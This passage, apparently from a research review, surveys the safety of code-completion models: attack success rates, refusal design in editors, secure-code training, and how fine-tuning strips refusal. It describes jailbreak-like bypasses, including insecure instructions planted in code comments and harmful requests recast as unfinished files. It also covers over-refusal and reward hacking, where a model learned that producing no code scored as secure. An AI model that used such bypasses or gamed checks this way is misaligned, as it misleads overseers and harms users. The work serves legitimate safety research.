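Let x be the Level 1 attack success rate of the Instruct model with infilling markers. The total drop then splits into two parts:

100.0 − 13.8 = (100.0 − x) + (x − 13.8)

If x is the chat model's rate with infilling markers, changing the model accounts for 100.0 − x of the 86.2-point drop, and changing the format accounts for x − 13.8. If x were 95%, chat training would account for only 5 points, and safety tuning would do little in an editor that kept using infilling markers. If x were 20%, chat training would account for 80 points and the new format for only 6.2. Chang and colleagues' experiments show that Instruct models can run with infilling markers, so this combination should be easy to test.

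A base model with search-and-replace is the other missing combination. It might have a low attack success rate without refusing, simply because it has trouble producing a valid search-and-replace block. Even Qwen's 32-billion-parameter Instruct model got only 54.4% of SAFIM's harmless tasks right in this format, so some of the attacks on Qwen may have failed for the same reason.

Formatting trouble probably doesn't fully explain why attacks failed, however. DeepSeek-V3 handled the format better than Qwen, with 73.7% on SAFIM, but had lower attack success rates. If bad formatting were the main cause, DeepSeek-V3 should have had the higher rates. Both chat models probably refused many of the requests, since search-and-replace puts the task in a chat message, which the model can answer with a refusal. Counting explicit refusals and measuring over-refusal on harmless completion tasks would settle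 much of this.

All the safety results come from one benchmark, and the main table leaves out SRI-Coder. The appendix with more benchmark results covers completion quality and has no further safety scores. The omission matters because SRI-Coder couldn't inherit the safety tuning of Qwen's Instruct models. The researchers trained it from Qwen's base models to avoid any overlap between Qwen's chat training data and their own. Its only safety training came from its own 100 safety examples, and it is unclear how much effect they had.

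So the model with the best completion scores isn't the one with the published safety scores. Qwen3-Coder is the obvious model to test next. The researchers say they have equipped this chat model family with search-and-replace, and its largest Instruct model scored 73.8% on SAFIM and 79.1% on ExecRepoBench in this format, so it may combine good completion with chat safety.

### Instructions and preferences in the infilling format

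Another approach is to keep the infilling format and add some features of chat models. Sun and colleagues added a separate section for an instruction, which the programmer writes as a specially marked comment, such as `#!filter out negative numbers`. The editor sends the instruction to the model with the code before and after the cursor.

They trained two base models on about 123,000 pieces of code with one to three lines missing, each paired with GPT-4.1's description of the missing lines. The average score rose from 87.8% to 94.7% on one test with instructions, and from 14.7% to 20.7% on a harder test built from real repositories. With no instruction, the models infilled about as well as before, as long as the instruction section came after the prefix. Placing it before the prefix made one of the two models worse at infilling.

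Training also made the models better at following instructions that conflicted with the surrounding code. DeepSeek-Coder followed 80.9% of the instructions that the researchers rewrote to contradict the code, up from 54.4% before training. A developer might take advantage of this by adding a safety instruction to every request. However, every training example answered the instruction with code, so the models had no chance to learn when to decline. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that following instructions more reliably could also make malware easier to produce, and they leave safety training for instruction-driven infilling to future work.

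Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation*, come closer to a method that could teach refusal. They took programming problems with known solutions, removed one block of code at a time and had a Qwen2.5-Coder Instruct model generate five replacements. Tests showed which replacements worked, and the researchers paired a working one with a similar one that failed. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For a prefix p, a suffix s, a preferred middle m₊ and a rejected middle m₋, the loss is

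L = −log σ(β [log(π(m₊ | p, s) / π₀(m₊ | p, s)) − log(π(m₋ | p, s) / π₀(m₋ | p, s))])

Here π is the probability from the model being trained, π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy of the original model, β controls the strength of the training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is computed only on the missing code. When DPO compares whole programs, it can also penalize correct code because it follows a mistake.

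Half of the training used infilling markers and half used a chat format, to preserve chat ability. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 88.4% to 90.9% on HumanEval, while ordinary DPO left it at 88.4%. This shows that preference training can work in the infilling format, but the preferences concerned only correctness. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes preference training for code security, which also differs from refusal, and the training uses ordinary instructions instead of gaps to fill.

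A developer could teach refusal with the same loss by using unfinished malicious programs, with a refusal as the preferred answer and the code that completes the program as the rejected one. Harmless programs that resemble malware would need the opposite preference to limit over-refusal. As of early December 2026, no published work seems to train refusal in the infilling format itself. Part of the difficulty may be deciding what the preferred answer should look like.

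### Filters around the model

A vendor can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Salva describes how Copilot does this in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*. Before the model runs, software checks the prompt for toxic language, relevance to programming and attempts to extract information about how Copilot works. Afterwards, it checks the suggestion for toxic language, relevance, obvious bugs, common vulnerabilities and details such as email addresses or passwords. An optional check looks for matches with public code. If a suggestion fails a check, Copilot shortens or discards it.

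None of these checks specifically covers malware. A filter for hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm could easily miss ransomware with ordinary variable names, and a vulnerability scanner could pass the same code if it was well written. Copilot may have other filters that GitHub doesn't describe, but the published list gives little reason to expect it to reliably block malicious completions.

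GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, an undated safety document, says that the models must produce only code edits and that their instructions include a mandatory refusal response for requests that may break GitHub's content policies. So at least one commercial autocomplete system gives its model a way to refuse. The card doesn't explain what the programmer sees when the model refuses. It lists tests for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks and vulnerable code, but gives no refusal or attack success rates.

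Filters can also block too much. According to NYU's *Banned*, an early version of Copilot had a coded list of 1,170 words that blocked both prompts and suggestions. The list included "Israel", "Palestine", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. In the user discussion *Copilot stops working on gender*, programmers complained that Copilot stopped giving suggestions when their code contained words such as "gender" or "sex", which a medical form might include. One called it a bug because the behavior was unexpected and undocumented.

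### What a refusal could look like in an editor

An empty suggestion is the easiest kind of refusal to add to autocomplete. An infilling model can make one by producing its end token immediately, which leaves the file unchanged and gives an attacker no code. But an empty suggestion looks the same whether the model is refusing or has nothing to suggest, so programmers couldn't object to mistaken refusals and researchers would have trouble counting them.

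Search-and-replace could produce empty suggestions by accident. The code Zhang and colleagues used to extract completions for scoring returns nothing when a reply has no replacement block. If an editor worked the same way, a chat model could clearly explain why it was refusing, and the programmer would never see the explanation.

A comment in the code would make the refusal visible, but if the programmer accepted it, it would become part of the file and of the model's context for later suggestions. In Python, a comment in the middle of a line could also break the code that follows the gap, because it disables the rest of the line.

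Showing the warning in the editor's interface instead of in the file avoids these problems. The model could output a special refusal signal, and the editor could then withhold the code and show a short notice. The tool still has to withhold the code because a warning alone would do little against someone who already knows the program is malicious. The notice is mainly for honest programmers whom the tool has refused by mistake.

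Some evidence suggests that programmers use safety information in an editor. *HiLDe* (2025) tested an assistant that let people choose between alternatives within a suggestion. Participants' code contained 2.67 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 3.89 when they used an ordinary assistant. These vulnerabilities were accidental, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a refusal. It does suggest that they will make choices within a suggestion instead of only accepting or rejecting all of it.

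A safety-tuned model could also give partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's shift away from training models mainly to either refuse or comply, and towards training them to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. In autocomplete, this approach would suit code with offensive variable names better than ransomware, where even a harmless-looking line may be the last one the program needs to work.

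False alarms would limit how often an editor could show a notice. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions a day for each programmer and wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless ones. Each programmer would see about five mistaken notices a day. If only one request in 100,000 were malicious and the tool caught 90% of those, the share of notices that were justified would be

(0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.2%

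These numbers are invented, but autocomplete runs so often that users would regularly see false refusals even if the rate were low. A rate that is tolerable in a chat assistant could make autocomplete very annoying. When the model refuses, the best design is probably to withhold the code and show a small notice that doesn't interrupt typing, with a way to ask for the reason or report a mistake.

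## Does chat tuning make completed code more secure?

Chat tuning makes completed code only slightly more secure in the models that researchers have compared directly. Chat models did far better than base models in Zhang and colleagues' search-and-replace tests, but most of that advantage disappears in tests of whether a model writes vulnerable code. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) tested four base models and six chat models. When a file contained an instruction to do something insecure, the base models wrote vulnerable code 86.5% of the time on average and the chat models 84.5%.

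### Ten models and an insecure comment

The models completed 700 small, unfinished Python web programs covering ten common weaknesses, such as letting a visitor's text alter a database query. Each file contained a comment with instructions to implement the insecure behavior. An attacker could plant a comment like this in code that a programmer later copies from a forum or a shared library. The models also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions.

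Five automatic detectors checked every completion: a code scanner, a tool that traces untrusted input through a program, a list of known bad patterns, a search for exposed secrets, and a small language model. A completion counted as vulnerable if any detector found a weakness of at least medium severity.

The models' completions were vulnerable 77.4% to 92.3% of the time with the insecure comment and 1.7% to 5.1% of the time on the ordinary tasks. Larger models weren't consistently safer. With the comment, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama had one of the lowest rates, at 77.6%, but the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase did equally well. On the ordinary tasks, the base models averaged about 4.3% and the chat models about 3.3%, so the gap was small there too.

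The two sets contained different tasks, so the comment alone doesn't explain the jump from about 4% to about 85%. The web programs already passed visitors' input towards something sensitive, so a model could easily have written vulnerable code without any bad advice. The difference in tasks matters less for comparing base and chat models, since both received the same files.

The chat models received prompts in their usual chat templates, while the base models received prompts with plain headings for the task, the input and the completed code. Every prompt included an instruction to complete the marked parts of the file. None of the models used infilling markers, so the results may not apply exactly to autocomplete.

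The exact rates also depend on the detectors. Without the pattern list, the rate with the insecure comment fell to 62–79% for eight models and 46–54% for the other two. Munir and colleagues read the completions to confirm that they did the requested task but didn't label the weaknesses by hand.

### When is a difference too small to matter?

An ordinary significance test can't show that two groups are the same, since a study may find no significant difference only because it is too small. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

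*Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain start to feel slightly better after a change of about 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter pain scale. If a trial rules out an effect of 9 millimeters or more in either direction, doctors can treat the therapy as making no meaningful difference.

Munir and colleagues set their margin at 10 percentage points. The difference between the base and chat averages was 2.0 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.5 to 9.5:

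−10 < −5.5 and 9.5 < 10

The whole interval lies inside the margin, so the two groups meet the test's criterion for equivalence. They would not meet it with a margin of 5 points, mainly because ten models are too few for a precise estimate. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

A 10-point margin is wide. If chat tuning cut vulnerable completions from 86.5% to 76.5%, the share with no detected weakness would rise from 13.5% to 23.5%, which many developers would care about. The test therefore rules out a large benefit from chat tuning but not a moderate one.

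The study included chat versions of three of the base models. The table compares each pair by the share of vulnerable completions with the insecure comment. Munir and colleagues report the interval for Granite. I calculated the other two with the standard formula, which also reproduces their Granite interval.

| Model family | Base | Chat | Reduction in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
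| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 | −0.3 to 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro 3B | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 | 5.3 to 11.0 |

The chat version did better in all three pairs. Granite's interval extends just past the 10-point margin, and its share of completions with no detected weakness rose from 7.7% to 15.9%. Munir and colleagues emphasize that chat tuning never made completed code less secure, and the pairs also suggest it helped a little.

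An older study, *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), also found that models wrote more secure code after ordinary instruction tuning. The share of secure programs rose for all six base models tested, by 2.8 to 9.6 percentage points and by about 6.5 on average. After tuning, roughly 30% to 40% of the programs were still insecure.

The Oxford models had only 3 to 13 billion parameters, and none was a commercial system or had heavy safety tuning. Such systems might do better, but other evidence isn't encouraging. In Kabanov's comparison, described earlier, at most 36% of the newest models' answers were both correct and free of the targeted flaw. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested the effect of telling five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to follow good security practice. Their average vulnerability rate fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%,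 a difference of about two of the 50 prompts given to each model, and these models are now old.

### Why refusal training doesn't fix insecure code

Refusal training teaches a model to recognize forbidden requests, but a request that leads to insecure code usually looks like ordinary work. In an example from He and colleagues, a function that creates an RSA encryption key is secure with `bits=2048` but insecure with `bits=1024`, which makes the key too short. The user's request is the same in both cases, so security depends on which number the model generates, and training it to refuse requests for ransomware does little to make the secure number more likely.

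In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini responded safely to 99.7% and 99.6% of requests for help with cyberattacks. On a separate set of coding tasks, only 67.9% and 64.5% of their programs passed a security scan. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap shows that how safely a model responds to malicious requests can be a poor guide to the security of its code.

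The Oxford comments were explicit requests for insecure behavior, unlike a request for an encryption key, so a model could reasonably have declined or written a safer version. Munir and colleagues show one case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a plain-language request for code with a particular weakness, then wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a comment in an unfinished file. This single example is from outside their main tests, but it resembles the results of RMCBench, where models refused less often when requests came as code instead of words.

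### Training on secure and insecure versions

Developers can instead train a model to write secure code. SafeCoder, a method from He et al., trains a model on pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. To find these pairs, the researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for likely security fixes and used the scanner CodeQL to confirm that each fix removed a weakness. This left only 465 examples. They added examples from earlier work, for a total of 1,268, and mixed them all with ordinary instruction data.

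SafeCoder trains only on the tokens that differ between the two versions. It raises the probability of the secure tokens and lowers that of the vulnerable ones:

L_secure = −Σ log P(secure token)

L_vulnerable = −Σ log(1 − P(vulnerable token))

Suppose `2048` and `1024` are each one token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The two losses are about 1.20 and 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.03, the losses fall to about 0.05 and 0.03. The rest of the program doesn't affect either loss, so the model isn't penalized for code that was fine.

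For the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, the share of secure programs was 57.0% in the base model, 66.6% after ordinary instruction tuning and 91.2% with SafeCoder. The model scored 35.9% on HumanEval with SafeCoder and 36.8% after ordinary tuning, so SafeCoder seemed to reduce coding ability only slightly. However, the security benefit mostly disappeared on types of weakness that the training data didn't cover, where the model scored 50.4% with SafeCoder and 49.3% without it.

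Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, tried to make up for the shortage of real examples with synthetic ones. They had a language model invent tasks likely to produce particular weaknesses, gave the tasks to the model they wanted to improve, and asked that model to repair its own vulnerable answers. They then used preference training to make it favor the repaired versions. They also included ordinary tasks where the normal code was the preferred answer, so that the model wouldn't add security checks everywhere.

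After Xu and colleagues trained the models, the share of vulnerable code fell from 50.57% to 33.47% in Phi-3-mini and from 52.04% to 26.04% in Code Llama 7B Instruct. Both models also did slightly better on coding tests. But the researchers had checked the training data with a type of static analyzer commonly used in security benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned to pass the analyzer's checks.

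### Code that is secure because it does nothing

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found that some of the apparent security gains came from broken programs. The study retested SafeCoder and three other methods, checking the same programs for both security and correctness. Most of the methods produced working code less often, and many did worse than the original model when programs had to be both secure and correct.

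The researchers read cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's insecure program had become secure but no longer worked. In 12 of SafeCoder's 20 cases, the model had removed the code related to the weakness.

They also found that scanners miss many vulnerabilities. In a sample of 44 programs that they checked by hand, CodeQL detected only 2 of the 21 vulnerable ones. SafeCoder's 91.2% was measured with CodeQL, so it is probably too high. However, He and colleagues adapted many of their test tasks from CodeQL's examples, which the scanner should handle better.

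### Newer training methods

PurpCode trains a model to reason about security before it answers. In the first stage, the model generates answers with relevant security rules in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it on the answers that pass automatic checks. The second stage is reinforcement learning on a mixture of secure coding, malicious requests, ordinary programming and harmless security questions.

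An early version of the reward had a similar problem. The model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that it gave 1 point for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code.

They also compared PurpCode with the earlier methods on one 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. All scores in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

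| Test | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CodeLMSec) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| Secure and working code (CWEval) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Safe responses to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 96.2 |
| Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | 86.8 | 23.2 | 87.2 | 96.8 |
| Correct programs (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

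ProSec made the model's code more secure and its responses to malicious requests less safe, so training can move the two properties in opposite directions. SafeCoder's near-perfect security score came with a collapse in helpfulness. But this comparison is a bit unfair, because He and colleagues designed SafeCoder for turning a base model into a chat model and said it didn't cover models that were already instruction-tuned.

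PurpCode has the best balance in the table, but its gain on CWEval is only 4 points. All the CWEval scores are multiples of 4, so the test probably has about 25 tasks and the gain may come from a single one. The much larger gain on CodeLMSec doesn't show whether the programs work.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, put more emphasis on preserving what the code does. Their method, SecCoderX, rewards a program when a separate model finds no vulnerability, but also compares its length and structure with the original model's answer. Deleting most of the program loses points. To score the results, they use an effective safety rate:

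ESR = (1/N) Σ sᵢfᵢ

N is the number of programs, sᵢ is 1 if program i is secure and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well it works. So a secure program that passes half its tests earns half a point.

| Chat model | Original ESR | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 19.96% | 17.15% | 11.60% | 21.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 28.44% | 19.49% | 13.08% | 31.91% |
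| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.45% | 20.15% | 20.53% | 35.82% |

SecCoderX's reported improvement of about 10% is relative to the original score and amounts to only 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. SecCoderX is still the only one of the three methods that beat the original models on this measure, and it slightly improved their HumanEval+ scores.

Wu and colleagues found that ProSec made models much worse at writing working code, while Liu and colleagues found no such decline. The two groups used different tests and models, and ProSec's lead author helped Liu's group set up ProSec. Both groups were comparing ProSec with their own methods, so a neutral comparison would be useful.

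The trade-off between security and correctness remains. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that methods that directly edit a model's weights often made code more secure but less correct. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used an idea similar to SafeCoder's, with reinforcement learning that rewards individual security-related tokens instead of whole programs. They report fewer vulnerabilities and better code overall.

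### Do the gains hold in code completion?

Secure coding probably carries over to completion better than refusal does, because a secure key size such as `2048` fits in the middle of a source file as easily as a weak one such as `1024`, while a refusal has no natural place there.

There is little direct evidence on whether chat tuning makes completed code more secure. SafeCoder, ProSec and SecCoderX all target chat models, and He and colleagues say that SafeCoder doesn't handle base models used for completion. PurpCode's training data includes about 21,000 prompts that start with harmless code and invite a vulnerable continuation, but the model receives them as chat instructions. An earlier method, SVEN, was designed for completion models. According to *CoGate* (2026), it learns a set of numbers that steers a model towards secure code without changing the model's weights.

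Dai and colleagues included StarCoder 1B, which they tested only on completion. On one benchmark, SVEN broke 68.42% of the programs that StarCoder had originally written both securely and correctly, and SafeCoder broke 52.63%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 19 programs. On the other benchmark, both methods broke 21.33%. So these methods can break working code in completion too, at least in a small and fairly weak model.

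To test whether the form of the task matters, Mou and colleagues rewrote some of the completion tasks in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) as natural-language requests. They found that the security of the code was consistent between the two forms. This was a small case study of existing models, and it did not train any of them to write secure code. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that trains a model to write secure code and then compares the security of its code in chat with that of the code it writes when using infilling markers.

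## How does further training weaken refusal?

Training a chat model on harmful examples can remove nearly all of its refusals, and training it on harmless examples often removes some of them. Two models described earlier became less safe without any training on answers to malicious requests: Mellum 2 after reinforcement learning on coding and similar tasks, and a Qwen2.5 model after ProSec's training in secure coding.

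### Harmful and benign data

Harmful fine-tuning uses data that contains harmful answers, and benign fine-tuning uses data that doesn't. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, compared their effects on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, both since replaced. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5, the most harmful.

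| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Everyday instructions, first set | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Everyday instructions, second set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Questions about images | Not tested | 0.0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. A small number of harmful examples undid safety tuning that had used far more data, and the models then complied with kinds of requests the examples didn't cover.

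Harmful and benign data aren't always easy to tell apart. Another dataset contained no harmful text and passed the content filters the researchers tried, but it trained the models to put obedience first. It raised the rates to as much as 87.3% and 72.1%.

Benign fine-tuning consistently weakened refusal more in four categories than in the rest: malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. The researchers guess that the original safety data may have covered these subjects less well. Each category had just 30 requests, but the malware result is a bad sign for code models.

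Newer models can lose even more of their refusal behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two chat models on the same 330 requests before and after training on a small set of everyday instructions. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

Extra safety tuning beforehand did not reliably help. It lowered the starting rate to 0% in both models, but the same benign training then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Both of the extra-tuned Qwen models ended up less safe than the ordinary one. A perfect refusal score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will keep refusing after further training.

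How much refusal weakens also depends heavily on the training method. The figures above come from training all of the weights. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights, Llama's attack success rate was only 2.4% after training on the small benign set and 44.8% after training on a set fifty times larger. Qwen's rates with LoRA were 4.5% and 9.1%. Since many people fine-tune downloaded models with LoRA, the highest figures probably overstate how much a small benign project usually weakens refusal.

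Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety. This is fair for Qwen, whose score on a broad knowledge test fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. But Llama's score fell much further, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training seems to have damaged that model more generally.

Other benign data can have similar effects. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in two chat models, though less than harmful data did. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one earlier study found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. Code is also highly structured, so it might be especially damaging.

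### When the benign data is code

The evidence on code is mixed. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks, including writing database queries. The table shows attack success rates on general harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B Chat | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
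| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Training on database queries clearly weakened refusal in Llama but barely affected it in Gemma. In Llama, it did less damage than training on conversation summaries, which are ordinary prose, so structured data isn't always the most damaging. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of task.

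In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics or sentiment classification. All three tasks raised attack success rates, and mixing harmful examples into the fine-tuning data raised them further.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, came closest to measuring the effect on a coding assistant. They fine-tuned five chat models on harmless examples of agents that solve problems by writing and running code, then tested the models on harmful tasks from RedCode. The last column of the table shows the percentage of responses that neither refused the task nor completed it, calculated by subtracting the first two columns from 100%.

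| Model | Attack success | Refusals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% | 41.5% → 31.3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% | 23.0% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% | 35.7% → 10.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% | 29.9% → 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% | 29.9% → 19.0% |

Attack success rose in every model, but the share of the increase that came from fewer refusals varied. Qwen's attack success rate rose by 27.7 percentage points, of which only 2.9 came from fewer refusals. The other 24.8 came from harmful tasks that it had previously failed to complete. Qwen had become a better agent, and its success rate on a harmless test also rose, from 70.2% to 85.5%. In GLM-4, fewer refusals account for the whole increase.

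Hahm and colleagues say that fine-tuning consistently lowered refusal rates. It did on the coding tasks, but in a parallel web-browsing experiment, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7% and its attack success rate rose from 14.3% to 57.1%. A higher attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become less likely to refuse.

Harmless code data can weaken refusal, but there is no good evidence that it does so more than other harmless data. None of these studies tested code completion in an editor. Further training may reduce refusals less in completion models, since they rarely refuse to begin with.

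### Reasoning training and distillation

Developers also keep training their own chat models, often to improve their reasoning. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families on five general safety benchmarks. They conclude that safety can be systematically weakened by later training and by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, in this case worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

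Distillation on reasoning examples can weaken refusal. In the clearest case, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, it raised the attack success rate on one benchmark of adversarially worded prompts from 7.9% to 58.6%. If the reasoning examples contained few refusals, this distillation was much like benign fine-tuning on a large scale.

"Systematic" seems too strong, however, because two other distilled models became more resistant to the same kind of prompt. At least two of the models also started from base versions, which had little or no safety tuning to lose. The researchers compared published models instead of training their own, so they couldn't separate the effect of distillation from other differences in the training data.

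They also found reasoning models generally easier to mislead through the prompt than the Instruct models built from the same base. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer is unsafe. For four models that can answer with or without reasoning, 16.3% of responses on one benchmark were unsafe with reasoning and 9.3% without it. If only the final answers count, the rate with reasoning falls to 10.8%, so most of the gap comes from unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Such responses still matter if users can read the reasoning, but they aren't the same as failures to refuse.

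### Harmful fine-tuning and malicious code

The best evidence on refusal of malicious code requests comes from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, in which Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models on harmful examples. Two were code models and three were general-purpose models that can write code. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench's cybersecurity requests and on part of RMCBench, before and after fine-tuning.

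| Model | HarmBench (cybersecurity) | RMCBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8.1% → 98.5% | 25.8% → 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 37.9% → 98.5% | 58.4% → 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% → 97.0% | 73.0% → 97.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% → 97.5% | 82.0% → 91.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0% → 95.0% | 54.5% → 96.6% |

After fine-tuning, all five models complied with almost every request. Several had not been very safe to begin with. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, already complied with 82.0% of the RMCBench prompts, so harmful fine-tuning could add at most 18 percentage points. The damage is clearest in Qwen2.5-Coder, which had refused or deflected most requests before fine-tuning.

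These rates aren't comparable with those from 2023 because Tian and colleagues counted any response with a severity score of 3 or more out of 5, while the 2023 study counted only the worst score. Tian's count therefore includes responses that engaged with the request even if the harm wasn't clearly severe. The lower threshold raises both the "before" and "after" figures, but it can't explain a jump from 8.1% to 98.5%.

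Harmful training data can weaken a code model's refusals even if it doesn't involve code. Separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B were trained on three harmful datasets of equal size, one general and two about malicious code or cybersecurity. The general dataset produced the highest attack success rate on all three malicious-code benchmarks. Screening training data only for malware would therefore miss the most damaging dataset.

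The experiment suggests that refusal of malicious code depends on something shared with other kinds of refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that one refusal direction can affect responses to many kinds of harmful request. The experiment doesn't establish that general harmful data is always worse, because it used only one model and three datasets, and the datasets probably also differed in how directly and fully their answers complied.

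*SoK* (2025) found that fine-tuning on non-code text also made models write more vulnerable code that still worked. Toxic comments caused a 34% relative increase in vulnerabilities, more than double the effect of harmless comments. The experiment measured security rather than refusal, so it only indirectly supports the result on malicious requests.

After harmful fine-tuning, the five models Tian and colleagues tested fully refused 59.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts on average, up from 4.3%. Losing the ability to refuse can't explain this result on its own, since it should have made refusals less frequent. The training may have scrambled which prompts trigger a refusal, or the automated judge may have misread damaged responses.

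### The first few tokens

Why is refusal so easy to undo? In the 2024 study, Qi and colleagues argue that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this "shallow safety alignment". To measure it, they took harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the predictions of the base and chat models at each position k in the answer. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

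D(k) = Σ P_chat(v) log [P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models tested, D(k) was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A simplified calculation shows why this would make refusal fragile:

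P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal at the start) × P(harmful answer, given no refusal at the start)

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 90% of the remaining cases. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%. If fine-tuning reduces refusal openings to 10%, the rate becomes 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, even if nothing else about the model changes.

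A test on base models supports the idea that a reply's opening words strongly affect whether the model refuses. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Olmo 3 behaved similarly in the tests described earlier. Safety tuning could therefore make a base model look safe just by making it likely to start with an apology.

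If the account is right, fine-tuning should do most of its damage at the start of a reply, and protecting the start should preserve refusal. The 2024 tests supported both predictions. During harmful fine-tuning, the model's output probabilities changed most for the first few tokens, and the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B Chat reached 87.9% very early in training. When the researchers penalized changes to the first five tokens much more than changes to later ones, the rate after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After fine-tuning on the harmless database queries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%, and the model still learned the task.

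Tian and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning made models much less likely to open with a refusal. Across their five models, the average probability of doing so ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before the fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 afterwards.

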